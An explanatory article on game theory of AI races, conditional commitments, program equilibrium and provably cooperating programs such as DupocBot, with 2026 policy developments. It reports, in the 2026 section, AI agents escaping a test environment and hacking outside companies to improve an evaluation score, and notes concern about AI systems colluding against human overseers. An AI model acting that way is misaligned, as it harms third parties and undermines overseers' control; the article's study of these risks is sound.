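# Cooperation between rival states or AI developers through shared code and mutual inspection

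## Why rivals race when both would gain from restraint

Cooperation through shared code and mutual inspection is a proposed way for rivals to keep an agreement when no court can enforce it. Each side lets the other examine how it makes decisions, and each makes its own restraint depend on what it finds. Each side may open up a computer program, an AI model or the standing rules of an institution. All of these are *decision procedures*, meaning whatever turns a party's information into its actions. The idea comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and researchers have since applied it to arms control and AI development. The rivals are mostly the United States and China, and the few companies that build the most capable AI models.

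These rivals already talk to each other and could easily sign an agreement. Keeping it would be harder, because each side may do better by secretly breaking it, and each knows this about the other.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Game theorists usually model this problem as a Prisoner's Dilemma. Two sides, A and B, each decide once, without seeing the other's decision, whether to race to build a dangerous technology or hold back. The table shows the value of each outcome to each side, with A's value first.

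| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B restrains, A gets 2 for restraining and 3 for racing. If B races, A gets −1 for restraining and 0 for racing. Racing is better for A in both cases, so A does not need to guess what B will do. B reasons the same way, so both race, and each gets 0 instead of the 2 each would get if both restrained.

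A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices, one for each player, such that no player would gain by changing only its own choice. Mutual racing is an equilibrium because a side that switched to restraint would fall from 0 to −1. Mutual restraint is not, because either side can move from 2 to 3 by *defecting*, which means breaking or declining restraint for its own advantage. The two outcomes in which only one side shows restraint are not equilibria either, since that side would gain by racing. Mutual racing is therefore the only equilibrium, even though both sides would prefer mutual restraint.

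Promises of restraint between A and B do not change the payoffs. An outside authority could change them by fining any side that raced. If the fine were more than 1, restraint would become the better choice whatever the other side did. Contract law does roughly this for two companies in one country, but no such authority stands over Washington and Beijing. AI companies do have courts to enforce their contracts, but competition law restricts agreements among rivals to hold back. Felstead (2026) warned that antitrust law might prevent even the coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had raised as a possibility.

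Axios (2026) described AI companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had described the United States and China in much the same way in an earlier interview with ChinaTalk. He said both sides would rationally keep advancing the technology for its economic and military value unless there was very strong evidence of danger.

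### When racing pays only if the other side races

Evidence of danger changes the payoffs. Suppose both sides come to believe that whoever wins the race may lose control of what it has built. The lone racer's payoff then drops from 3 to, say, 1, and the rest of the table stays the same. If B restrains, A now gets 2 by restraining and 1 by racing, so A restrains too. If B races, A still gets 0 by racing and −1 by restraining, so A races. The game is now a *trust dilemma*, also known as an assurance game or stag hunt. It has two Nash equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual racing, and both sides prefer mutual restraint.

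Whether A should restrain depends on how likely it thinks B is to do the same. Let *p* be A's estimate of that probability and *T* the payoff to a lone racer. Restraining is worth 2*p* − (1 − *p*) on average, or 3*p* − 1, and racing is worth *Tp*. Restraint is therefore the better choice when *p* is above 1/(3 − *T*). If *T* is 1, A must be more than 50% sure that B will restrain. If *T* is −1, so that winning the race alone is as bad as losing it, the threshold is 25%. The threshold approaches 100% as *T* rises towards 2. Above 2, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma again, and racing is the better choice for A however sure it is of B.

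So *verification*, the means by which one party checks that another keeps an agreement, has to achieve different things in the two games. In a trust dilemma, monitoring has to raise *p* above a threshold, and rough monitoring may be enough. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, even perfect foreknowledge is not enough by itself, because if A knows that B will show restraint, A also knows it would get 3 by racing. A's restraint has to be tied to B's in a way that A cannot escape.

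Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks, is a trust dilemma. They start from the assumptions of those who want the United States to race, which are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are informed, rational and above all anxious to survive. They argue that these assumptions imply three dangers. First, a nuclear-armed rival that saw such a project nearing completion would have reason to attack it. Second, a system able to overwhelm great powers would also threaten its owner's survival if it escaped control, and a race leaves little time to prevent that. Third, the few people in command of the system would hold the same advantage over their fellow citizens. A state that took these dangers seriously would prefer that nobody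 built superintelligence.

Katzke and Futerman use more lopsided payoffs than the ones above. Each side gets 10 if both restrain and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, A expects to do better by restraining if it thinks the chance that B will restrain is more than one-ninth. This is why Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could be "far from perfect" and still be good enough. They also suggest that two states might hardly need verification if each could show the other that it was reliably rational.

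That last step is less certain. Whether *T* is 3 or 1 depends on beliefs about a technology that does not yet exist, and two governments can hold different beliefs. Suppose A fears losing control and puts *T* at 1, while B is confident in its engineers and puts it at 3. B races whatever A does. A knows this and races as well, so the only equilibrium is mutual racing, even though A is in a trust dilemma. A would need assurance about B's view of the risks as well as B's conduct, and B's view is harder to observe than a data centre.

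Katzke and Futerman also give an example of how a frightened state can still choose to race. A government thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance of its rival building one if it doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. Everyone may want mutual restraint and still fail to achieve it because they lack a modest amount of confidence that their rivals will also hold back.

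### Promises that nobody can enforce

International relations scholars call the inability to make a promise binding the *commitment problem*. The economist Thomas Schelling illustrated it in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) with a kidnapper who loses his nerve and would like to let his captive go. The captive would gladly promise not to talk to the police, but both men know that once free he would have no reason to keep quiet. Schelling suggested that the captive could win his release by making himself vulnerable. He could give the kidnapper a secret that would ruin the captive if revealed, which would give the captive a reason to stay silent.

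The political scientist James Fearon put the problem at the centre of the study of war in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys things, so there should always be some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. If two states dispute a territory worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose 10 through the fighting itself, then each expects 40 from war. Both would do better with any split that gives each more than 40. But suppose one state is growing stronger and next year would win nine times in ten. The weaker state could then expect nothing from a war (a tenth of 100, less the 10 lost in fighting), and the stronger one could take nearly everything by threat alone. The rising state may sincerely offer a permanent even split, but it cannot stop its own future government from reopening the question, so its rival may prefer to fight now for an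 expected 40. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) traced several apparently separate causes of war to this mechanism, and identified large, rapid shifts of power as the source of the problem.

If advanced AI is as decisive as its champions hope, a race to build it would shift power toward the leader. The leader might promise to share the benefits or to stop at an agreed line, but it may soon have no need to keep that promise.

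The usual remedy is to repeat the game. If A and B play the game in the table every year, each can threaten to race for ever after the other's first defection. Defecting then gains 1 once (3 in place of 2) and loses 2 in every later year (0 in place of 2), so a side will keep to restraint if it values next year's payoff at least a third as much as this year's. But the threat only works if the victim can still compete. Suppose a single defection has a probability *q* of ending the contest for good and leaving the defector with 3 every year from then on. The required fraction then rises from a third to 1/(3(1 − *q*)). It is two thirds when *q* is one half, and once *q* reaches two thirds no amount of patience is enough. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows, in a model of two AI firms, that restraint is also harder to sustain when each can hide its newest capabilities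 for a while.

### The problem in 2026

From 2023, Anthropic's safety policy committed the company to hold back models whose safeguards were not ready, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. A company that keeps such a promise while others race gets the −1 payoff in the table.

On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to score better on a cybersecurity evaluation. According to Axios, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training, and later said the world might have to "pace the rate of AI development". A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind,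 OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives were among the signatories. The number of signatories later passed 1,300.

The frontier lab employees behind the open letter worried that automating AI research might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools that a slowdown would require, but they did not ask for a slowdown. The letter, as reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, gives the reason that every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", which describes a Prisoner's Dilemma.

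*1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, in The Next Web, collected critics' immediate objections. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies paced themselves. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote that the signatories "could just stop". These objections conflict, because if China would not wait, as Catalini implies, following Sinofsky's advice leads to the −1 cell. Others suspected established companies of trying to shut out newcomers. The game does not rule this out, since an agreement among leading companies can serve their own interests.

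The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, called the signatories' term "pacing" vague. It proposed defining pacing as setting thresholds for the kinds of automated AI research that pose severe risks, and moving talent and computing power elsewhere once a company crosses one. The signatories would have to agree on something like this before any inspection, because inspectors can't check a promise without knowing what would break it.

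In September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they could verify its safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law prevents this. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as compliance could be verified. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, without waiting for others, in contrast with February. A company probably gives up much less by granting this access alone than by slowing down alone, and the access provides the verification that a later agreement would need.

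Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that an unregulated race was a recipe for the worst outcomes, but objected to letting the industry police itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wished to slow. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called for laws that would include speed limits on AI systems improving themselves. But he wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build it first and that it is possible to build AI safely. Someone who believes both has a high value for *T*, at least where China is concerned, and would not be much reassured by Katzke and Futerman's arithmetic.

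Governments have gone less far. Xinhua (2026) reported in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* that during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, the two countries agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a communication channel for AI-related incidents. Such a channel can stop an accident from looking like an attack, but it doesn't limit what either side builds or give either side anything to inspect.

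Xi and Donald Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They remained far apart on AI, as reflected in the Euronews (2026) headline *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne (2026), in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This pledge is harder to verify than a limit on missile silos, because satellite images can be used to count silos but not to tell whether an officer or a program chose a target.

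Some specialists think states should not aim for binding deals at present. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) judges that mutually binding agreements with real enforcement are probably not possible right now. He proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the risks for the sake of its own security, whatever the other does, and the two share testing methods and learn how seriously the other takes the problem. In the terms of the table, his proposal assumes that much safety work is not a dilemma, because a country benefits from doing it even if its rival does not. That seems right for measures such as testing models for dangerous abilities. It is less plausible for slowing down, where the whole difficulty is the disadvantage of acting alone, and Sheehan grants that his approach may not be enough.

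### Making restraint conditional

A needs a believable way to restrain itself if, and only if, B does. A *conditional commitment* is a binding promise to act in a certain way if the other side has bound itself to do the same, or can show that it will. When both sides make one, neither can race while the other restrains. A can no longer get 3 by racing alone, because any move towards racing releases B from restraint, and it no longer risks getting −1 by restraining alone. Its remaining choice is between mutual restraint, which gives it 2, and a mutual race, which gives it 0.

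Katzke and Futerman argue that no realistic commitment between states could change the relative payoffs when a state's survival is at stake. Their example is a public pledge, which a government can break with some damage to its reputation, and the argument is strong against such pledges. A conditional commitment does not need a penalty larger than the gain from breaking it, because the other side's matching response removes that gain. But it works only if neither side can change course after the other has inspected it, and a sovereign government can overrule almost anything it has set up.

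In one of the three forms of proposal, each side hands its decision to a computer program that can read the other side's program before it acts. Game theorists have proved that such programs can make mutual restraint stable even in the Prisoner's Dilemma, an outcome they call a program equilibrium. The proofs assume that each side will run the program it shows. Engineers are working on narrower guarantees of this kind for AI. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* gives as examples a proof that a set of chips is running only finished models, and a proof that a training run is following agreed code and data. Amodo builds equipment for this purpose, so it has an interest in arguing that verification is needed.

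A party that cannot read its rival's code may still be able to predict what the rival will do. It might simulate the rival, or notice that the rival reasons so much like itself that the two will probably reach the same decision. Two copies of one AI model are the clearest example, and governments are a much weaker one. A rival that knows it is being studied also has a strong reason to behave well until the study ends.

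In the remaining form, both sides hand part of the decision to a *delegate*, a program, AI agent or device that acts for one party or for several jointly. The rivals might build an inspector together, or each might check an agent that the other has built and instructed to obey a treaty. Neither then has to trust the other's leaders, but both have to be satisfied that nobody has secretly designed the delegate to serve other interests.

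## Agreements written as programs that read each other

Game theorists model an agreement between programs that read each other as a *program game*. It has four steps:

1. A and B each write a program, without seeing the other's.
2. Both submit their programs, and after that neither can change anything.
3. Each program receives the full text of the other as input, runs, and outputs one action: cooperate (restrain) or defect (race).
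4. The two actions determine the payoffs, as in the table in the previous section: 2 each for mutual restraint, 0 each for mutual racing, and 3 and −1 when only one side races.

In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, A can secretly switch from restraint to racing without changing B's action. In the program game, A can only switch by submitting a different program, which B's program will read.

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz defined a stable outcome of this game in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). Write run(*a*‖*b*) for the action that program *a* outputs after reading program *b*. If A submits *a* and B submits *b*, A's payoff is

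U_A(*a*, *b*) = u_A(run(*a*‖*b*), run(*b*‖*a*)),

where u_A is A's payoff in the original table. A pair of programs (*a*\*, *b*\*) is a *program equilibrium* if U_A(*a*\*, *b*\*) ≥ U_A(*a*, *b*\*) for every program *a* that A could have submitted, and the same holds for B. In other words, it is a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs.

Mutual racing is still one such equilibrium. Players may submit a program that ignores its input and always defects, and if B does so, no program can get A more than 0. The question is whether the program game also has better equilibria.

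*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) also counts the rules of institutions and the weights of an AI model as programs. Weights are the numbers, fixed by training, that determine how the model behaves. The paper's theorems, however, are about programs in the strict sense, which always stop and always give the same output for the same input.

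### A deal between exact copies

The simplest program that can sustain mutual restraint compares the other program's text with its own. If the two are identical, it cooperates; otherwise, it defects. J. V. Howard described such a program in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988), well before Tennenholtz generalized the idea. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues named it CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). The program needs access to its own text, which programmers can provide with a standard trick called quining.

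If A and B both submit CliqueBot, each program finds a perfect match, both cooperate, and each side gets 2. If A submits any other program, B's CliqueBot finds a mismatch and defects, so A gets −1 by cooperating or 0 by defecting, both worse than 2. A can't get 3 by defecting while B cooperates, because B's program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, which would cooperate too. The same holds for B, so the pair is a program equilibrium, and it requires neither a court nor a second round of play.

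Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that a trivial edit breaks an agreement that requires the two programs to be exact copies. If A's engineers add a comment, a note to human readers that the computer ignores, A's program behaves as before, but its text no longer matches B's, so B's program defects. Two CliqueBots written in different programming languages also defect against each other. Barasz and colleagues warn that a population of such programs would resemble a war between incompatible cliques. A programmer could list other acceptable texts, but someone would have to choose them in advance.

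Requiring identical programs may be tolerable for a single treaty. Governments already negotiate the exact wording of texts, and they could do the same with a short program. But each side has its own ministries, laws and AI models, which will never match the other side's, so each would have to hand the decision to a new program written for the purpose. If one side then fixed a harmless bug in its program, the agreement would end.

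### How many agreements programs can support

CliqueBot sustains one agreement in one game. A *folk theorem* gives the full range. (Game theorists use the name for a family of results that circulated among them before anyone published a proof.) Two conditions define the range. A pair of payoffs is *feasible* if it is a weighted average of the pairs in the table, which A and B could obtain by letting a lottery pick the cell. It is *individually rational* if each side gets at least what it can guarantee itself whatever the other does. For A, that guaranteed amount is

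v_A = max over A's strategies of (min over B's strategies of u_A),

and v_B is the same for B. In the table both are 0, because a side that races gets at least 0, and its rival can hold it to 0 by racing too. Let F be the set of feasible pairs. The theorem is then that (x_A, x_B) is an equilibrium payoff if and only if it belongs to F, x_A ≥ v_A and x_B ≥ v_B.

One half of the result is that no equilibrium can give A less than v_A, since A could always submit a program that ignores B and plays A's guaranteed strategy. For the other half, the two sides write programs that carry out the agreed plan if they recognise each other and otherwise limit the opponent to its guaranteed amount. CliqueBot is the special case in which the plan is restraint and the punishment is racing. Tennenholtz proved a theorem of this type for programs.

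In *A commitment folk theorem*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) proved a folk theorem for conditional commitments in general. Such commitments can easily conflict or leave the outcome open. If A promises to do whatever B does and B promises to do the opposite of A, no pair of actions keeps both promises. If both promise to match each other, mutual restraint and mutual racing each keep both promises, so the promises do not determine the outcome. Kalai and colleagues avoid both problems by making each side's action depend on the other side's commitment instead of its action. A picks a commitment device d_A and B picks d_B. A's action is then r_A(d_A, d_B) and B's is r_B(d_B, d_A), so every pair of devices leads to exactly one outcome.

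"A Commitment Folk Theorem" shows that a single "universal" set of simple devices is enough to reach every feasible and individually rational payoff of a two-person game. The commitments are also voluntary, since each player can still play the original game without committing. This matters for sovereign states, which nobody can compel to take part. If A declines to commit while B has a device that holds back only in response to A's matching device, B races and A gets 0, so taking part is in A's own interest.

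The range includes agreements that are bad for one side. Suppose the agreed lottery calls for mutual restraint one time in three, and for A alone to restrain the other two times. A then averages 0, the same as in a mutual race, while B averages 8/3. This is still an equilibrium, because A would also get 0 by backing out. The theorem does not determine which of the many possible agreements two rivals would settle on.

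Private information narrows the range of outcomes that commitment devices can sustain. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) covers players who each know something the other does not. It adds the condition that payoffs be *incentive compatible*, meaning that neither player can gain by acting as if its private information were different. The previous section described a rival whose confidence in its own engineers is hard to observe. If an agreement works only when that rival reveals its confidence honestly, and the rival would gain by lying, even perfect commitment devices cannot sustain the agreement.

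### Asking for a proof

The constructions above rely on each side recognising a text or device that both already know. When programs are written separately, each needs another way to tell whether the other will cooperate. One program could run the other to see what it does, but if the other does the same, neither ever finishes (the next section describes ways round this). Barasz and colleagues use mathematical proof instead.

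FairBot is a program that cooperates with another program if and only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. It searches for this proof in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Arithmetic can express statements about programs because any program can be encoded as a number, so a statement about its output becomes a statement about numbers.

FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. It cooperates only if it has proved in Peano arithmetic that the other program will cooperate, and Peano arithmetic proves only true statements. Barasz and colleagues call such a program *unexploitable*. FairBot defects against a program that always defects, because no such proof exists, and cooperates with one that always cooperates, because the proof is easy.

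FairBot as just described is a mathematical ideal, since a search through all possible proofs might never end. Critch's version has a limit, *k*, on the length of the proofs it considers. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, call it DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", and Duclaux and colleagues call it DupocBot:

- Search for a proof, of at most *k* symbols, that the other program cooperates with this one.
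- If the search succeeds, cooperate.
- Otherwise, defect.

Two DupocBots can cooperate when they meet, though this isn't obvious. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, and neither has an instruction to go first, so it seems that both searches must run to the limit and fail, leading both bots to defect. Critch reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, without hints, what would happen, and all of them got it wrong at first, as he had.

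### Why two copies cooperate

Two DupocBots cooperate if *k* is large enough, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. The notation □P means "there is a proof of P". Löb's theorem is that if a system such as Peano arithmetic can prove □P → P ("if there is a proof of P, then P is true"), it can also prove P.

By Löb's theorem, a sound system can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true" only if it can also prove P itself. This is surprising, because one would expect a sound system to be able to prove that statement for any P.

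Consider first two FairBots with no limit on proof length, and let P be the statement that both cooperate. If there were a proof of P, each program would find it and cooperate, as its code requires. So □P → P is true, and anyone can prove it by reading the code. By Löb's theorem, there is then a proof of P, so both searches succeed and both programs cooperate.

Löb's theorem may seem to be doing all the work here, so it is worth seeing why it holds in this case. Critch and colleagues give the argument in four steps, which run as follows in symbols:

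1. Logicians know how to construct a sentence that refers to itself. Let Ψ be a sentence that means "if there is a proof of Ψ, then both programs cooperate", or Ψ ↔ (□Ψ → P).
2. Suppose there is a proof of Ψ. Then there is a proof of □Ψ → P, because that is what Ψ amounts to. There is also a proof of □Ψ, since one can prove that a proof exists by writing it out and checking it. Together these give a proof of P. So □Ψ → □P.
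3. The code of the two programs gives □P → P. Combined with step 2, this gives □Ψ → P. But that is just what Ψ means, so the argument has now proved Ψ.
4. Since there is a proof of Ψ, □Ψ is true. By step 3, P follows, and both programs cooperate.

The self-reference in step 1 replaces the endless chain in which A proves that B proves that A proves, and so on. Neither program has to rely on the other's cooperation without proof. The only fact about their behavior that the argument needs is that they cooperate when they find a proof of cooperation.

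The same reasoning does not prove that both programs defect. That would require a proof of defection to make the programs defect, and their code contains no such instruction. They defect only when their search for a proof of cooperation fails, so the reasoning leads only to cooperation.

The programs can cooperate even if their code differs, for example by a changed comment. Let A₁ be the statement that the first program cooperates with the second, and A₂ the statement that the second cooperates with the first. The code gives □A₂ → A₁ and □A₁ → A₂. A proof of "A₁ and A₂" contains a proof of each statement and would therefore make both true, so Löb's theorem applies to the pair. Barasz and colleagues, who credit the original result to Vladimir Slepnev, show that two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages, and in many cases even if they use different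 axioms.

With the limit restored, the proof also has to fit within *k* symbols. Here p(*k*) is the statement that two DupocBots with limit *k* cooperate, and □ₖ means "there is a proof of at most *k* symbols". Critch proved a bounded version of the theorem. If the system can prove □ₖp(*k*) → p(*k*) for every *k* above some value, then p(*k*) has a proof of at most *k* symbols for every *k* above some second value. The proof fits when *k* is large enough because its length grows much more slowly than *k*, and writing down the number *k* takes only about log *k* symbols.

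Two DupocBots form a program equilibrium for the same kind of reason as two CliqueBots. Each side gets 2, and a deviator could do better only by getting 3, which requires defecting while DupocBot cooperates. This can't happen because DupocBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate.

### The price of insisting on proof

If DupocBot could only search for a proof by trying every string of symbols, it would be useless in practice, because the search time grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues reply that the order of the search doesn't affect the result, so the designers could put the right proof first and both programs would finish in a fraction of a second. Two rivals who had negotiated their programs could attach the proof to the agreement, and the programs would only have to check it.

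A harder limitation is that cooperation has to be provable. DupocBot defects unless it can prove within its limit that the other program will cooperate, so it can defect against a program that would have cooperated. Critch and colleagues consider this a virtue because it rewards others for writing code that is easy to analyse. But nobody can currently prove much from a large AI model's weights about how it will behave, so a DupocBot facing one would almost always defect. Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge the gap between such toy programs and large neural networks, and hope that research into the inner workings of models will narrow it.

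Barasz and colleagues object to FairBot on different grounds. FairBot cooperates with programs that would cooperate with anyone, so it gets 2 when it could get 3. Their alternative, PrudentBot, also requires a proof that the other program defects against a program that always defects. PrudentBot is unexploitable, cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and exploits unconditional cooperators. Exploiting harmless programs may have little appeal for someone who wants to prevent a race, but Critch and colleagues suggest that PrudentBots could drive unconditional cooperators out of a population, which would leave defectors with no one to exploit.

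No program is best against every opponent, because for any program someone can write an opponent that punishes it for some arbitrary feature of its code. Barasz and colleagues show that the same problem arises even among programs that decide by proof.

### Giving the benefit of the doubt

Critch and colleagues also studied the mirror image of DupocBot, called CupodBot or CUPOD, for "cooperate unless proof of defection". It searches for a proof of at most *k* symbols that the other program will defect, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. It sounds friendlier than DupocBot, and it never takes advantage of another program, because it defects only when it has proved that the other defects.

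Two CupodBots nevertheless defect against each other when *k* is large. The argument above applies with "cooperate" and "defect" exchanged. A proof that both defect would make both defect, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists, and both programs find it. Two copies of the trusting program therefore race, whereas two copies of the suspicious one show restraint.

Critch and colleagues put the DupocBot version of the puzzle to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty over several presentations. After about five minutes of small-group discussion, some 95% expected the search to fail and the programs to defect, most of them because of the endless chain of proofs about proofs. Two other tempting approaches also fail. Working up from smaller values of *k*, as one might in a repeated game, doesn't help because DupocBot never examines versions of itself with a smaller limit. Both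 outcomes may seem consistent, but only one is possible because the program always gives the same output for the same input.

Critch and colleagues apply this idea to institutions, since a company's bylaws or a government's published rules can be read much as one program reads another's code. They imagine two institutions whose representatives have inspected each other's policies, culture and staff. Each has a settled policy of cooperating once it knows that the other will. The two then sign a "cooperative affidavit", a joint statement predicting that both will cooperate, with the inspection records attached. The affidavit is a statement of fact, not a contract, and adds no means of enforcement. Its prediction comes true because the members of each institution read it, learn that the other side will cooperate, and follow their existing policy by cooperating too.

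Critch and colleagues also warn that some institutions get along mainly because they don't understand each other well enough to predict betrayal. If these institutions become transparent without changing their policies, a prediction of defection can be self-fulfilling in the same way. The researchers therefore advise institutions to adopt DupocBot's policy before revealing their workings. If this advice is right, the order matters for rival states too, because mutual inspection could do harm if each side's standing policy was to hold back only until it became confident that the other would race.

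Barasz and colleagues are more cautious. They think governments and corporations may be more like the paper's programs than individual people are, but they do not think the comparison is easy to apply. Their caution seems right, because DupocBot's code determines what it will do, whereas a ministry's rules leave gaps, and its leaders interpret the rules and can rewrite them. An inspector can therefore form a well-founded opinion about what a ministry will do, but cannot prove it.

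Critch and colleagues have a version for uncertain conduct, in which a program cooperates with probability *q* if it can prove that the other cooperates with probability at least *q*. Two such programs both cooperate with probability at least 2*q* − 1. This guaranteed minimum falls quickly as conduct becomes less reliable, from 80% when *q* is 90% to 20% when *q* is 60%. It still requires a proof about the other program's probability of cooperating.

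### Checking the proofs by machine

If 95% of a trained audience misjudges two three-line programs, negotiators should not rely on their own reading of longer ones. Duclaux and colleagues put the theory into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines over about two months. The researchers designed the definitions and statements, and because Lean checks the proofs, readers don't have to trust whoever or whatever wrote them. Critch's bounded theorem had rested on an assumption about how efficiently a proof system can check its own proofs. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker version of that assumption for the system they chose, and the weaker version is enough.

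They also found a mistake in an exercise that Critch and colleagues had offered as easy, about a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other defects". The answer given was that it cooperates with an unconditional cooperator, but in fact it defects against everyone. A proof that the program defects would also prove the conditional, because "I cooperate" would be false, and the program would then defect as its code requires. By Löb's theorem, it follows that the program does defect, whatever the other program is like. That three specialists misread a program of a few lines is a strong argument for machine checking in any agreement written as code.

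Duclaux and colleagues then settled what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot, which Critch and colleagues had left as a conjecture. The two programs look like mirror images, which suggests that they take opposite actions. This was hard to prove because swapping "cooperate" and "defect" in the programs does not swap them in the proof system that the programs use. Duclaux and colleagues built a proof system in which swapping the names of the two actions turns any proof into another proof of the same length. With this system, the two programs must take opposite actions. DupocBot is unexploitable, so it cannot cooperate while CupodBot defects. It therefore defects and CupodBot cooperates, each by default because its search for a proof has failed.

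The table shows the payoff to the program on the left against each opponent for large *k*, based on the outcomes that Duclaux and colleagues proved.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | DupocBot | CupodBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| **DefectBot** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **DupocBot** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| **CupodBot** | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

CooperateBot always cooperates and DefectBot always defects. None of the other three programs does better than DupocBot against any opponent except CooperateBot.

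The full study had eight programs. The other four decide by simulating their opponent against a simpler program. One of these, TitForTatBot, cooperates if the opponent would cooperate with CooperateBot. Duclaux and colleagues allowed each player to choose among the eight programs at random, with any probabilities, and computed all the equilibria. These fall into three groups:

- In the first group both sides always cooperate and get 2. Each side submits DupocBot with a probability of at least one-ninth in every one of these equilibria, and no other program appears in all of them.
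- The second contains a single equilibrium, in which both cooperate with probability 11/18, or about 61%, and each side averages 1.5.
- In the third both sides always defect and get 0.

Cooperation is possible when programs can read each other's code, but it isn't certain. If A expects B to submit DefectBot, which always defects, A has no reason to submit a different program.

Duclaux and colleagues simulated large populations of programs to see which equilibrium might emerge. The programs met at random, and a program became more common whenever it scored above the population's average. All 1,000 populations started from random mixtures of the eight programs and reached full cooperation. DupocBot survived in all 1,000, and in 955 of them it survived alongside CooperateBot and TitForTatBot.

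The result held up fairly well under two changes. When Duclaux and colleagues added two "troll" programs, one of which cooperates with every program except DupocBot, 97.5% of the populations still reached full cooperation. The second change was to the assumed outcome of two pairings that nobody has been able to settle. In each, the opponent would cooperate only because it has found that DupocBot does not cooperate with DefectBot. To prove that the opponent will cooperate, DupocBot must prove that a search as long as its own would fail, and nobody knows whether a short enough proof exists. The main results assume that it doesn't. Under the opposite assumption, 95.9% of the populations reached full cooperation.

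These populations are a poor model of two great powers. Washington and Beijing would each choose once, and neither would be replaced by a more successful type. The starting mixtures also gave DupocBot a decent share. In the populations that got stuck, nearly everyone defected and DupocBot was rare, so it gained only when it met another DupocBot and spread very slowly. Two rivals already in a race are more like those stuck populations than a random mixture, so they would probably have to agree to switch together.

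Duclaux and colleagues worry about AI systems that should check on one another but instead collude against their human overseers. In their application, mutual cooperation is the failure rather than the goal. The mathematics is the same as for rivals trying to cooperate, so better tools for cooperation between AI systems could also be better tools for collusion.

### Language models as the programmers

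People wrote all the programs described so far and designed them to have provable properties. Real rivals would probably use AI models to draft their programs and to study the other side's. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well large language models do both.

The researchers first tested whether models could predict, from a strategy's code, whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent that always cooperates. They used 239 strategies from a public research library. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88.0% of the time after the researchers had removed comments and replaced revealing strategy names. It was still right 84.2% of the time after they had replaced nearly every name in the code with a meaningless string, so it was not just relying on labels. Asking models to reason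 step by step improved accuracy a great deal, raising Mistral Small's from 40.2% to 79.7% on the original code. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict.

Much stronger models released since then would presumably score higher. But a prediction that is wrong one time in eight is much weaker than a proof, and a program that treated it as one would lose the guarantee that makes DupocBot safe.

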